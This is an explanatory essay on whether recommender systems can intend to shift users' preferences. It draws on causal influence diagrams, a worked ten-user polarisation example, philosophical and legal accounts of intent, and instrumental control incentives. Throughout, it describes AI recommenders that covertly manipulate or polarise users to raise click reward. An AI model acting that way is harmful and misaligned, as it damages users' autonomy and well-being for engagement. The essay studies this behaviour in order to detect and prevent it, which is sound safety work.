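# Whether recommender systems can intend to change their users' preferences, and how path-specific objectives are meant to prevent it

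## How a recommender can gain by changing its users

A recommender system chooses which items to show a person, such as the next video, the order of posts in a feed, or the product at the top of a page. Its operators train it to increase a measurable response, usually clicks or watch time. But what people see also affects what they think and like, and a reward based on clicks is the same whether users already had a taste or acquired it from the feed. Researchers have therefore asked whether a recommender can change its users' preferences on purpose, what "on purpose" could mean for software, and how to build a recommender that doesn't do this. One way researchers have proposed is to use a path-specific objective, which rewards the system for clicks that its posts earn directly but not for clicks that result from a change in the user.

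The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping AI under human control, put the worry in plain form. Social media companies typically design their selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items on offer. One would expect the best way of doing this to be showing people what they like to click on. Russell replies that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because the system can then feed a predictable user items with a high chance of a click. People with more extreme political views, he adds, tend to be more predictable in this way. (He allows that there may be some category of article that die-hard centrists reliably click on, but finds it hard to imagine what it would contain.)

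From there he moves within a few lines to the resurgence of fascism and the possible end of the European Union and NATO, though one paragraph of argument is little support for such large claims. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes more cautiously that the effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism. He is as firm as before about the mechanism, claiming that algorithms that pursue clicks over the long term will learn to make people more predictable.

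An endnote in the 2019 book narrows that claim. A simple supervised learning algorithm, which predicts from past data whether a user will click on an item, may not have the effect unless it runs inside an A/B testing framework, where the operator tries out variants on live users and keeps whichever does better. Russell says that bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which option earns the most reward, and reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn to maximise reward over a series of actions, will have the effect if they keep track of the user's state or of past interactions with the user. In the A/B case, the learner predicts only the next click, but if the test runs long enough for users to change, the operator will end up keeping the variant whose users changed in a profitable direction.

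Predictability is only one reason a changed user might be worth more. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two others: a platform may have more content for some preferences than for others, and a strong liking for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a mild interest in several. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes the general case, in which a machine gradually changes a person's preferences in ways that make them easier to satisfy. He notes that the powerful have long used propaganda to do something similar. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well by ordinary engagement measures, as long as the user stayed engaged.

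The technical literature mostly uses a smaller example. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) describes an algorithm that recommends a series of posts. Its designers want it to get clicks by matching posts to each user's interests, not by using polarising posts to manipulate the user into clicking more predictably. Both methods produce clicks, so a reward that counts only clicks does not distinguish between them.

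Everitt and colleagues refer to the user's opinions, while Russell refers to preferences. The difference matters little here, since both are states of the user that affect how he or she responds to content. Clicks, however, are behaviour, and a system can increase them without changing that state, for instance by better matching the user's existing tastes.

### Changing users, gaining from it, and aiming at it

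In the passage from *Human Compatible* the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind in order to maximise its reward. That sentence contains several claims at once. It is worth asking them separately:

- Does the system change its users' preferences?
- Does it gain from the change?
- Does it act in order to bring the change about?

Carroll and colleagues hold that any recommender policy will influence user preferences to some extent, even one that shows items at random. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise treats preference change as natural, and treats large or rapid shifts driven mainly by the system as the problem, especially when they leave the person worse off. The questions are then how much preferences change and in which direction, and for a long time there was little evidence from live platforms on either. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much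 undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Measuring it is difficult partly because outsiders can hardly monitor a deployed recommender without its owner's permission, and partly because new behaviour need not come from a new preference. Someone who discovers a channel and then watches all of it may have liked that sort of thing all along.

A recommender gains from changing a user's preferences only if the change alters the user's later behaviour and that behaviour counts towards the reward. A museum guide on a flat fee, for example, earns nothing extra by talking a visitor into loving baroque painting. Everitt and colleagues formalise this condition as an instrumental control incentive. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe that a recommender cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but a capable system that optimises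 over many steps could shift the user gradually.

A recommender that would gain by changing its users does not necessarily aim to change them. As the same paper on manipulation explains, a system may have an incentive to influence people and never act on it, because it had too little data or training, or because its learning settled on a strategy that was good enough. Manipulative behavior doesn't prove that a system has such an incentive either, since a system with random settings could in principle be highly manipulative by chance.

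In a more ordinary case, it is hard to infer a recommender's purpose from its results. Suppose provocative posts draw more clicks on the day they appear. A recommender would then show them even if they never changed anyone's opinions. Suppose they also polarise users, and later clicks rise too. Someone who saw only the posts, the polarised users and the rising clicks could not tell this system from one that shows the posts for their effect on opinion. Telling them apart requires a way to work out what each system would have shown if the posts had left opinions unchanged.

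### Causal graphs, interventions and nested counterfactuals

In a causal graph, each node represents a variable and each arrow a direct causal influence. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with an example from Judea Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the security company may call if the alarm goes off. The graph therefore has arrows from burglar to alarm, from earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to call. It shows only this structure, so one also needs a model to specify how likely an earthquake is to trigger the alarm.

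A structural causal model fills in the graph with functions. Each variable has a structural function that determines its value from the values of the nodes with arrows into it and a background variable, which represents everything the graph omits (faulty wiring, say). All the chance in the model is in the background variables, so once their values are set, every other value follows. This lets us hold a single case fixed (this house on this night with this wiring) and ask what would have happened if one thing had been different.

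We pose such a question as an intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), which replaces the function for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If someone sets the alarm off by hand, the company may call, but a burglary becomes no more likely, because effects only follow the direction of the arrows. Hearing the alarm without knowing what set it off does make a burglary more likely, because it is evidence of one. Similarly, a platform's records might show that people who see provocative posts hold polarised opinions, but perhaps only because the system sends such posts to people who were already polarised. The posts' effect on opinion is what happens under do(post = provocative), where the system shows a provocative post regardless of who the user is.

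Sometimes one wants to follow an effect along one route and block it on another. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use the case of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision may affect test results directly, and it may also affect them through attendance. To isolate the part that runs through attendance, one works in two steps:

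1. Set the lecture to online and work out what attendance would be.
2. Go back to the actual situation, in which the lecture is not online, force attendance to the value from step 1, and work out the test results.

The answer is a nested counterfactual, which is the value an outcome would take if one variable were as it would have been under a different action, with all else unchanged. It is written as *T* with subscript *A*<sub>*l*</sub>, the test result *T* given the attendance *A* that would have followed from the online lecture *l*. The model assigns this a definite value even if no real classroom ever combines an offline lecture with online-lecture attendance, because the structural functions give an output for every combination of inputs.

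### The recommender's graph

A causal influence diagram adds a decision-maker to a causal graph. It has decision nodes, whose values the agent chooses; utility nodes, whose expected sum the agent tries to maximize; and ordinary nodes for the other variables. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses. Adding structural functions and probabilities for everything except the decisions turns the diagram into a structural causal influence model. Adding the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action from what it knows, turns that into an ordinary structural causal model, which supports all the interventions and nested counterfactuals just described.

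The simplest model of a recommender that Everitt and colleagues give has three nodes. Posts are the decision, clicks are the utility, and the user's opinion is an ordinary node between them. An arrow runs from posts to opinion because what people see influences what they think, and another runs from opinion to clicks because people with different opinions click differently. A third runs straight from posts to clicks because the same person is more likely to click on some posts than others. Posts can therefore affect clicks directly or by changing the user's opinion. Good service in the ordinary sense, which means showing posts that suit users as they are, works through the direct path, and Russell's worry is about the path through opinion.

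In this graph, the nested counterfactual is the number of clicks one post would get if the user held the opinion that a different post would have produced. Everitt and colleagues use this quantity, with political and apolitical posts as the two options.

Drawing the graph requires judgement. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often unclear which nodes are right, and that a person's preferences and beliefs may not be as distinct as two separate circles suggest. A square marked "decision" represents the software as a system that optimises something, but doesn't establish that it has purposes. Whether such a system can be described as having intentions is a separate question.

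### Ten users

A small numerical example illustrates the graph. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real platform.

A recommender shows a user one post, either provocative or neutral, and later shows more content. The provocative post brings 0.3 expected clicks immediately and the neutral post 0.5, so users on average prefer the neutral one. The user is equally likely to be any of ten people, of whom one becomes polarised whatever the system shows, seven become polarised only if they see the provocative post, and two never do. Later, a polarised user yields 0.9 expected clicks and any other user 0.4.

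The background variable here is which of the ten people the user is. Given this variable and the post, the structural function for opinion returns "polarised" or "not polarised", and the function for clicks adds the immediate clicks to the later ones.

| | Provocative post | Neutral post |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate clicks | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Polarised users out of ten | 8 | 1 |
| Later clicks | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45 |
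| Total | 1.10 | 0.95 |

The provocative post gets 0.15 more clicks in total, although users like it less. It gets 0.20 fewer immediate clicks but 0.35 more later. All of the later gain comes from the seven people whose opinion depends on the post (0.7 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.35). The other three click later at the same rate whichever post they saw.

The result depends on how many people the system can sway and how far ahead it plans. Each person it can sway adds 0.05 to the later clicks that the provocative post earns over the neutral one. With four such people instead of seven, the two posts would tie, and with three the neutral post would come out ahead. This fits a remark by Carroll and colleagues that a system with little power to influence people will usually have little incentive to try. With these numbers, a recommender that counted only immediate clicks would compare 0.3 with 0.5 and show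 the neutral post, but it would show the provocative post if that post drew more immediate clicks.

If one of the seven saw the provocative post but held the opinion they would have had after the neutral one, their immediate clicks would still be 0.3. Their later clicks would fall from 0.9 to 0.4, because they would not have become polarised. Averaged over all ten people, later clicks would be 0.45, as in the neutral column, and the provocative post's total would be 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75. Without its effect on opinion, the provocative post therefore scores 0.20 lower than the neutral one, entirely because it gets fewer immediate clicks.

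## Intending an outcome, foreseeing it, and whether a machine can do either

In the ten-user example, a recommender that looks ahead shows the provocative post, but it would show the neutral one if posts had no effect on opinion. Whether it therefore intends to polarise people depends on what counts as intention, which philosophers and lawyers debated long before the question arose for software.

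### Reasons and plans

The modern discussion begins with Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). On her account, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the agent can truthfully answer "I didn't know I was doing that", or "something made me jump", which gives a cause of the movement but no reason for it.

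Anscombe's main example is a man who pumps poisoned water into the tank of a house. If asked why, he could say that he is moving his arm up and down to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the people who live there. These answers describe one action more and more fully, and the last gives the intention with which he acts. The pump also clicks in a noticeable rhythm. He can hear the clicking, but he isn't pumping to produce it, and none of his answers mentions it.

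People also have intentions about things they have not yet started to do, and Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) centers on these. Someone who intends to fly to Boston next week has settled whether to go, so she works out how to get to the airport and turns down a lunch that would clash with the flight. Bratman calls this commitment, and it separates an intention from a mere desire, since a person can have conflicting desires without choosing between them. Philosophers also use "intentional" in a technical sense for any mental state that is about something, such as the belief that it is raining, whether or not it involves a purpose.

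Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, consider only the intention with which a system acts, which they tie to the reasons for its decision. They set aside plans for the future and states of mind. This is also the sense of intention that matters for Russell's worry, which is that a recommender shows a user a particular post because doing so will make the user more extreme, whether or not it planned this in advance.

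### Two bombers

An agent can be certain that its action will have a result without acting for the sake of that result. The standard illustration comes from Jonathan Bennett's lectures *Morality and Consequences* (1980). A terror bomber attacks a town to kill civilians, because their deaths will demoralise the enemy and shorten the war. A tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory in a similar town, knowing just as surely that civilians will die. One way to test for intention is to ask whether each man would still drop his bombs if he believed that no civilian would die. The tactical bomber would, because he would still destroy the factory, but the terror bomber would have no reason to.

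The recommender in the ten-user example is like the terror bomber. But suppose the provocative post brought 0.6 immediate clicks instead of 0.3. Its total score would be 1.40, of which 0.35 would still come from polarising people. Without the effect on opinion, it would score 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05, still more than the neutral post's 0.95. This recommender polarises the same seven people out of ten and gains just as much from it, but the polarisation is a side effect because the recommender would have shown the post anyway.

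Bratman, who compares the terror bomber with a strategic bomber instead of a tactical one, adds further signs of intention. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the civilians. If he learns that a planned troop movement would prompt the enemy to evacuate them, he has a reason to call it off, which the strategic bomber does not. And if the first raid leaves them alive, he will look for another way. Similar behaviour could count as evidence of intention in software. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on manipulation, suggest that if a system adapts its behaviour to maintain or increase its influence on a person, this looks like the result of planning. A recommender that dropped provocative posts as soon as they stopped shifting a particular user, and found something else that did, would be much more suspicious than one that kept showing them regardless.

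### Dead, or only apparently dead

Bennett saw that the distinction is hard to defend. The terror bomber's plan requires only that the enemy believe the civilians are dead until the war is over. It would work just as well if the civilians only looked dead and got up after the surrender. So perhaps the bomber intends only that they appear dead, and their actual deaths are a side effect, which seems absurd. Philippa Foot had raised the same difficulty in 1967 with a party of explorers trapped in a cave behind a fat man stuck in the exit. They blow him up with dynamite and claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the harm is so close to what the agent aims at that separating the two looks like a trick.

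A recommender can be defended in the same way. If the seven people in the example clicked at the higher rate while keeping their old opinions, the reward would be the same, so the defender says the system intends the clicks and merely foresees the changed opinions.

One answer is to look at how the plan actually works. The terror bomber has no way of making people seem dead except killing them, and in the example the post has no way of raising later clicks except by changing opinion. If an agent intends an end and uses the only means to it, it seems fair to say that it intends the means as well. This answer works better for the bomber than for a real recommender, because everyone knows what death is. A person might come to click more because of a new political opinion, a habit of checking the phone in bed, or a vague anger they want to feed. Click records alone would fit any of these explanations.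 Carroll and colleagues raise a related possibility, that a system might influence some part of a person's mental state for which psychology has no concept. The system would then have changed the user as a means to more clicks, but it would be false to say that it intended to change the user's *opinion*. Anyone who wants to protect users should therefore describe what they are protecting fairly broadly.

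### What people call intentional

Ordinary speakers don't apply the bombers' test consistently. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In the version half of them read, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will increase profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and the environment suffers. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and the chairman is equally indifferent to the benefit.

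Of those who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about help said that he did *not* help it intentionally. His reasons are the same in both stories, and he would have gone ahead even without any effect on the environment. Knobe concluded that people's view of whether an effect is good or bad influences whether they call it intentional. Other philosophers have suggested that people were really expressing blame and chose "intentionally" as the closest available word.

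Either way, the finding should make one careful with the claim that feeds polarise people on purpose. A company that adopts a profitable algorithm, hears that it will polarise users and doesn't care is very nearly Knobe's chairman. Most people would probably say that such a company polarised its users intentionally, even if the polarisation had nothing to do with why it adopted the algorithm. (Knobe asked about a human chairman, so his numbers are no guide to what people would say about the software itself.)

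### Direct and oblique intent

English judges have often declined to define intent for juries and left its meaning to the jurors' good sense, which looks risky given Knobe's findings. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) assembles the legal concept from cases, draft bills and textbooks so that a court or a programmer could apply it to an algorithm.

People directly intend what they aim at. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, uses the term "conscious object". A person can intend a result without liking it, as when a patient goes to the dentist to have a tooth pulled. The result can also be unlikely. An assassin who fires from very far away and hits the victim despite expecting to miss still directly intended to do so. Otherwise, people could attempt crimes with impunity as long as they were unlikely to succeed. Direct intent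 also covers the means people choose to achieve their aims. In a 1960 English case, a defendant had bribed a mayor because he wanted to expose corruption, and the court held that he still intended to corrupt a public official.

Oblique intent covers side effects that a person foresees as virtually certain. Someone plants a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes. By the bombers' test he does not intend their deaths, since he would still plant the bomb if the plane were empty. But English law lets a jury find that he intended them if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and he appreciated that it was. The Model Penal Code classes such results as caused "knowingly", one step below purpose. Under a 1993 Law Commission draft, the test is what the person knows will happen *if the plan succeeds*, so a bomber can't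 avoid a finding of intent because his bomb was unreliable. Ashton also reports an exception for people whose purpose is to avoid the harm, such as a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause injury, because the fire would kill the child.

In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton argues that formal definitions of intent need to include oblique intent, because a definition limited to aims can label unacceptable results as unintended side effects. Ashton expects algorithms to cause criminal kinds of harm more often as side effects than as aims. Oblique intent also spares a court from having to work out exactly what the algorithm was aiming at.

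Changing someone's opinion is not a crime, but the legal standard of virtual certainty can still be applied to it. The provocative post changes any given user's opinion with probability 0.7, which is well short of virtual certainty. If the system shows it to ten users, each drawn independently from the same mix, the chance that it changes nobody's opinion is 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about six in a million. An operator who knew these figures would be practically certain that the post would change at least one user's opinion, while remaining unsure about any particular user. Ashton makes the same point about reckless risk-taking, where a tiny chance of harm can become a large one if the action is repeated often enough.

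### Ashton's requirements for a definition

Ashton's preprint sets out twelve requirements, or desiderata, for a legal definition of intent that would fit algorithms. Ward and colleagues work from a list of seven, which they take from the version published in 2022:

1. An agent can intend a result of its action only if it foresees that the action can cause it. Freak accidents don't count.
2. A directly intended result need only be foreseeable, and may be unlikely.
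3. What counts is the agent's own judgement of what it can foresee and what causes what, even if that judgement is mistaken.
4. An agent can intend a result and fail to achieve it.
5. An agent that directly intends an end also directly intends the steps necessary to reach it.
6. An agent can obliquely intend a side effect without wanting it.
7. An agent intends a future result of its future actions only if it is committed to taking them.

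Russell's case depends mainly on the requirement about necessary steps. If a recommender aims at later clicks and can get them only by polarising people, then it directly intends to polarise them. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out the requirement about side effects because they want to capture only direct intent. That choice is reasonable for explaining why a system acted, but a court deciding whom to punish might include the requirement.

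Ashton's own definition in the preprint shows how hard it is to pin down an aim. An agent directly intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. Software may have no stated aim concerning the result, so Ashton also counts the last condition as met if, by the agent's own estimate, another available action was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this with the example of someone who knowingly points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, and who could hardly deny aiming to do harm.

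Perhaps not, but the substitute counts far too many effects as intended. The provocative post brings 0.6 immediate clicks, but the neutral post was available and would have polarised fewer people. A recommender that could observe and forecast polarisation would therefore count as directly intending it, even though it would have shown the provocative post whether or not it polarised anyone. The tactical bomber would also count as directly intending the harm he foresees, since he could have stayed at home.

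### Can a recommender intend anything?

So far the discussion has assumed that a recommender is the sort of thing that can have reasons. A sceptic can deny this with a short argument:

1. To intend an outcome, an agent must desire it (or something it leads to), believe that its action will help to bring it about, and be committed to acting accordingly.
2. A recommender has no desires, beliefs or commitments.
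3. Therefore a recommender intends nothing, whether clicks or changed opinions.

The way a social media feed ranks posts makes the second premise plausible. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes how such a system removes posts that break the platform's rules, narrows the rest to about 500 candidates, scores each by how engaging it is likely to be for the user, and then reorders the list, for instance to add variety. In the simplified scoring formula that Brown reproduces, the probability of a share counts ten times as much as the probability of a like, the probability of a comment counts three times as much, and probable clickbait lowers the score. It is hard to find a desire in this weighted sum, and it has no term for what the user will think in the future.

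Daniel Dennett would reject the second premise. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that one could predict a chess computer's moves by studying its circuits or its program, but that in practice the best way is to assume it wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out what it ought to do. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted in this way really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. This standard can seem too easy to meet, since, as Dennett points out, one could describe a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wishing to remain there. He answers that this description predicts nothing about the lectern that one couldn't predict already.

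By that standard, attributing desires to the weighted sum adds nothing to the formula. But if a system has learned over millions of interactions to maximise long-run watch time, and nobody can read its internal workings, the best available prediction may well be that it will choose whatever keeps the user watching over the coming month.

Functional accounts, which count anything that functions as a belief or desire as one, reach a similar conclusion. Ashton's list of the capacities that intent requires is largely functional. The agent must be able to choose actions, predict their results, and prefer at least one state of the world to others. Ashton says that anything could meet these conditions, algorithm or not. But a learner that is still trying actions at random to find out what they do can hardly intend the results, because it cannot yet predict them.

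Model-free reinforcement learning is the hard case. The system learns how much reward to expect from each action without building a model of how the world will respond. Ashton thinks that such systems plan implicitly, because their estimates of future reward influence what they do now. But the first of the seven requirements is foresight of the particular result, and an estimate that provocative posts get 1.10 clicks does not show whether the clicks come from polarised users or contented ones. The system might settle on a post *because of* its effect on opinion, in the sense that training would have favoured a different post if this one had no such effect, even though nothing in the system represents opinion. Whether this counts as intention depends on whether the foresight must be in the system itself or need only be in the process that shaped it.

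The sceptic's first premise, that intention requires commitment, is open to doubt. A driver who swerves to avoid a dog intends to avoid it, without needing the kind of plan Bratman describes. Anscombe emphasised answering the question "Why?", but she still said that a cat is stalking a bird, although nobody can ask the cat. Where future conduct does matter, Ashton says that an algorithm whose policy no longer changes is arguably committed to acting in a particular way. Ward and colleagues similarly define the intention with which an agent chooses its whole policy, which includes its later decisions.

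In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) dispute the first premise as it applies to law. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a report on inner mental states. The law routinely infers intent, imputes it and even treats it as a fiction, in order to give contracts effect, allocate blame and manage risk. If so, a machine's lack of a mind need not stop a court from treating its conduct as intentional. This is of limited help with recommenders, because imputing intent to allocate blame doesn't explain why the system showed a post, and a designer needs to know the reason in order to remove it.

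Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test for intent, which checks whether a system acts differently once someone has secured the outcome in another way. They offer it partly in response to Murray Shanahan, who cautions in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". The word "intends" is harmless if it means only what the test measures, but readers don't set aside the rest of its meaning. Someone who hears that a feed intends to polarise people may also suppose that it has a view about politics, or knows that it is doing wrong. Ward and colleagues also concede that a very broad range of systems can have intent under their behavioural definition, which is most appropriate for systems that one can model well as rational agents.

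The sceptic is probably right that most recommenders lack intentions in Bratman's full sense. But Russell's worry requires only that an effect on the user can be one of a system's reasons for selecting a post, and the sceptic's argument gives no grounds for denying this unless having reasons requires a mind.

### Acting as if

Carroll and colleagues choose a more guarded wording. In their definition, a system manipulates someone if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change that person intentionally and covertly. They arrive at this by examining four things that earlier writers had associated with manipulation:

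- *Incentive*: the influence would raise the system's reward in training.
- *Intent*: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that they are making no claim about minds or moral status.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of the specific ways in which the system is trying to change them. Recommenders may meet this condition almost by default, since few people understand how their feeds work.
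- *Harm*: the person ends up worse off than if the system had not acted.

The final definition leaves out harm because political advertising may threaten a person's autonomy without doing measurable damage, and because any list of harmful changes in belief would be politically contentious. Covertness matters a great deal, however. A program that orders maths exercises is designed to change what students believe, but if the students know this and agree to it, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion.

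The words "as if" are there because some systems have no real incentives. For example, nobody trained a feed that shows the newest posts first, so it has no reward to increase. Carroll and colleagues still want to be able to call such a system manipulative. One of their examples is a recommender that is just a lookup table, a fixed list that pairs each situation with an action. It counts as manipulative if it happens to steer everyone covertly across a wide range of settings, but probably not if it steers one person in one setting and acts at random everywhere else. They also use the term attempted manipulation for a system that plans to exploit a weakness its users don't have. Similarly, a person can be guilty under English law of attempting a crime that was impossible from the start.

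Carroll and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that any behaviour fits some incentive. One can always define an objective that gives one point for doing exactly what the system did and none for anything else. The system has then acted as if it were pursuing that objective, just as Dennett's lectern can be described as having got what it wanted. Their remedy is to count only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. This explains the verdict on the table that steers a single person, since an objective that picked out that one setting would be about as complicated as the behaviour itself. They mention as a measure Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No general procedure can calculate that length, so the remedy works better as a principle than as a test. Ward and colleagues have a case when they complain that it is "not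 precisely clear" what the formula means.

### The system's intention or the company's

The companies that run feeds have intentions in the ordinary sense. Whoever decided that a share should count ten times as much as a like in Brown's formula intended to favour posts that people share. But they did not necessarily intend the ways of getting posts shared that the system learned. Carroll and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where a system manipulates people although its designers neither planned nor foresaw it. They stress that they are not absolving the designers.

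When a company deliberately trains a feed to change its users' opinions, the company is clearly to blame. Ashton compares this to the use of any other tool. If an algorithm does something that would be a crime for a person, and its owner intended this, the owner is guilty. Blame is harder to assign when the owner wanted only clicks and the algorithm learned to change opinions as a way to get them. There may then be a harm for which nobody is criminally responsible, since the owner did not intend it and the algorithm is not a legal person.

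Courts have barely begun to deal with this. The nearest case that Ashton discusses is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led to trades at about 250 times the going rate, and the exchange cancelled them as a mistake. The favourable price came from a program whose author had set it months earlier, in case the market ever ran out of data. Because the program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the court looked to the programmer's state of mind when he wrote it. The exchange lost because nobody had shown that he knew anyone accepting that price would be doing so by mistake. This approach suits a price that a person typed in, but not a recommender that learns its behaviour after its engineers have finished writing it, because there is no equivalent moment at which to examine what they knew.

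Carroll and colleagues suspect that some companies are already reluctant to monitor how their systems affect users, because doing so could leave them holding incriminating evidence. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, however, courts sometimes treat people who avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. Ashton argues that a settled definition of intent for algorithms would strengthen this legal response. Intent in an algorithm would not prove intent in its owner, but once anyone could test for it, the owner would find it harder to plead ignorance.

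## The incentive to influence clicks and opinions

We can ask whether polarising users would earn a recommender more clicks without settling whether it can intend to polarise them. The question about clicks is easier because the answer depends only on the reward and on how users react to posts, so nobody has to look inside the software. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess player, who often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. A chess program has the same incentive, and knowing this helps to predict its moves as long as the program is "smart enough" to do what helps it win.

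Everitt and colleagues make the idea precise with the instrumental control incentive. They refined it from an older concept, value of control, which is too broad.

### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent could earn more by setting the variable itself. To check this, one works out the most the agent can expect to earn by choosing its policy. One then also lets it replace the structural function for the variable with any other function of the same inputs, and sees whether the maximum goes up:

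max<sub>π</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] < max<sub>π, *g*</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[*U*<sub>*g*</sub>]

Here π is the policy, *g* is the replacement function, *U* is total utility and E is the expected value.

In the ten-user example, the recommender can score at most 1.10, by showing the provocative post. If it could set opinions directly, it would polarise everyone and show the neutral post, which gets more immediate clicks, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.40. Opinion therefore has value of control. We can also add a variable for which of the ten people the user is, representing the opinions and leanings they arrived with. A recommender that could set this variable would choose the user who becomes polarised whatever it shows, and would again score 1.40. This variable therefore also has value of control, even though no post can change it.

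Everitt and colleagues find the same thing in a fuller version of the recommender's graph. It separates the user's original opinions from the influenced opinions that the user holds after seeing the posts, and it adds the system's model of the original opinions, which informs its choice of posts. Every one of these variables can have value of control, because each has some route to clicks. (The exact rule is that a directed path must run from the variable to a utility node, once we have deleted any arrows that bring the agent information it can't use.)

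Carey and colleagues object that value of control overstates the incentives that shape what an agent does. A chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even if the program could not cause this. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would like to control the weather, but his sprinkler has no effect on it. To predict what he will do, we need to know which variables he can influence as well as which ones he would benefit from influencing.

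### The definition

An instrumental control incentive combines the two requirements in a nested counterfactual. There is one on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy π<sup>∗</sup>,

E<sub>π<sup>∗</sup></sub>[*U*<sub>*X*<sub>*d*</sub></sub> | *pa*] ≠ E<sub>π<sup>∗</sup></sub>[*U* | *pa*]

The right-hand side is what the agent expects to earn by following its policy. The left-hand side is what it would expect to earn if it followed the same policy but *X* took the value that some other decision would have given it. The symbols work as follows:

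- *pa* is the decision context, meaning everything the agent knows when it chooses. The recommender in the ten-user example knows nothing about its user, so it has only one context.
- *d* is the alternative decision, and *X*<sub>*d*</sub> is the value that *X* would have had under *d*, with the background variables unchanged.
- *U*<sub>*X*<sub>*d*</sub></sub> is the total utility when *X* has that value and the agent's actual decision has all its other effects as usual.
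- E averages over the background variables, which here means over the ten people.

Everitt and colleagues don't specify in their formula which alternative *d* has to be. Carey and colleagues are more explicit in their earlier version of the definition, which requires only that *some* alternative make a difference.

In the ten-user example, the recommender can show either the provocative post or the neutral one. The only optimal policy is to show the provocative post, which earns 1.10. That post would earn only 0.75 if each user held the opinion they would have had after seeing the neutral post. Because the two values differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

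Everitt and colleagues offer another way to picture this in their post on incentives. Imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one of which affects the world only through the variable in question, while the other has all the remaining effects. The agent has an incentive on the variable if the first copy makes a difference to its utility. For the ten users, the four combinations are:

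| | Opinions as after the provocative post | Opinions as after the neutral post |
|---|---|---|
| Provocative post on the screen | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Neutral post on the screen | 1.30 | 0.95 |

In either row, moving from one column to the other changes the total by 0.35. If the recommender could choose a post separately for each effect, it would use the neutral post for immediate clicks and the provocative one for opinions, and would get a total of 1.30. The real recommender can show only one post, so it must choose between 1.10 and 0.95.

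The definition requires only that the two sides differ, so an agent can have the incentive without acting on it. Suppose the provocative post could sway three people instead of seven, and the other six never became polarised. The neutral post would then be the better choice, with 0.95 against 0.90, because the provocative post would gain 0.15 in later clicks but lose 0.20 in immediate ones. But if the neutral post's users had the opinions that the provocative post would have produced, the neutral post would earn 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10. The recommender therefore still has an incentive to influence opinion, even though its best choice is to show the neutral post and leave those three people's opinions unchanged.

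### The natural indirect effect

Statisticians already called the difference between the two sides of the formula a natural indirect effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Judea Pearl studied how to divide the effect of a cause into the part that runs through some intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the cause stays as it is and the intermediate variable takes the value it would have had under a different cause. Everitt and colleagues point out that an instrumental control incentive corresponds to a natural indirect effect from the decision to utility through *X* under every optimal policy.

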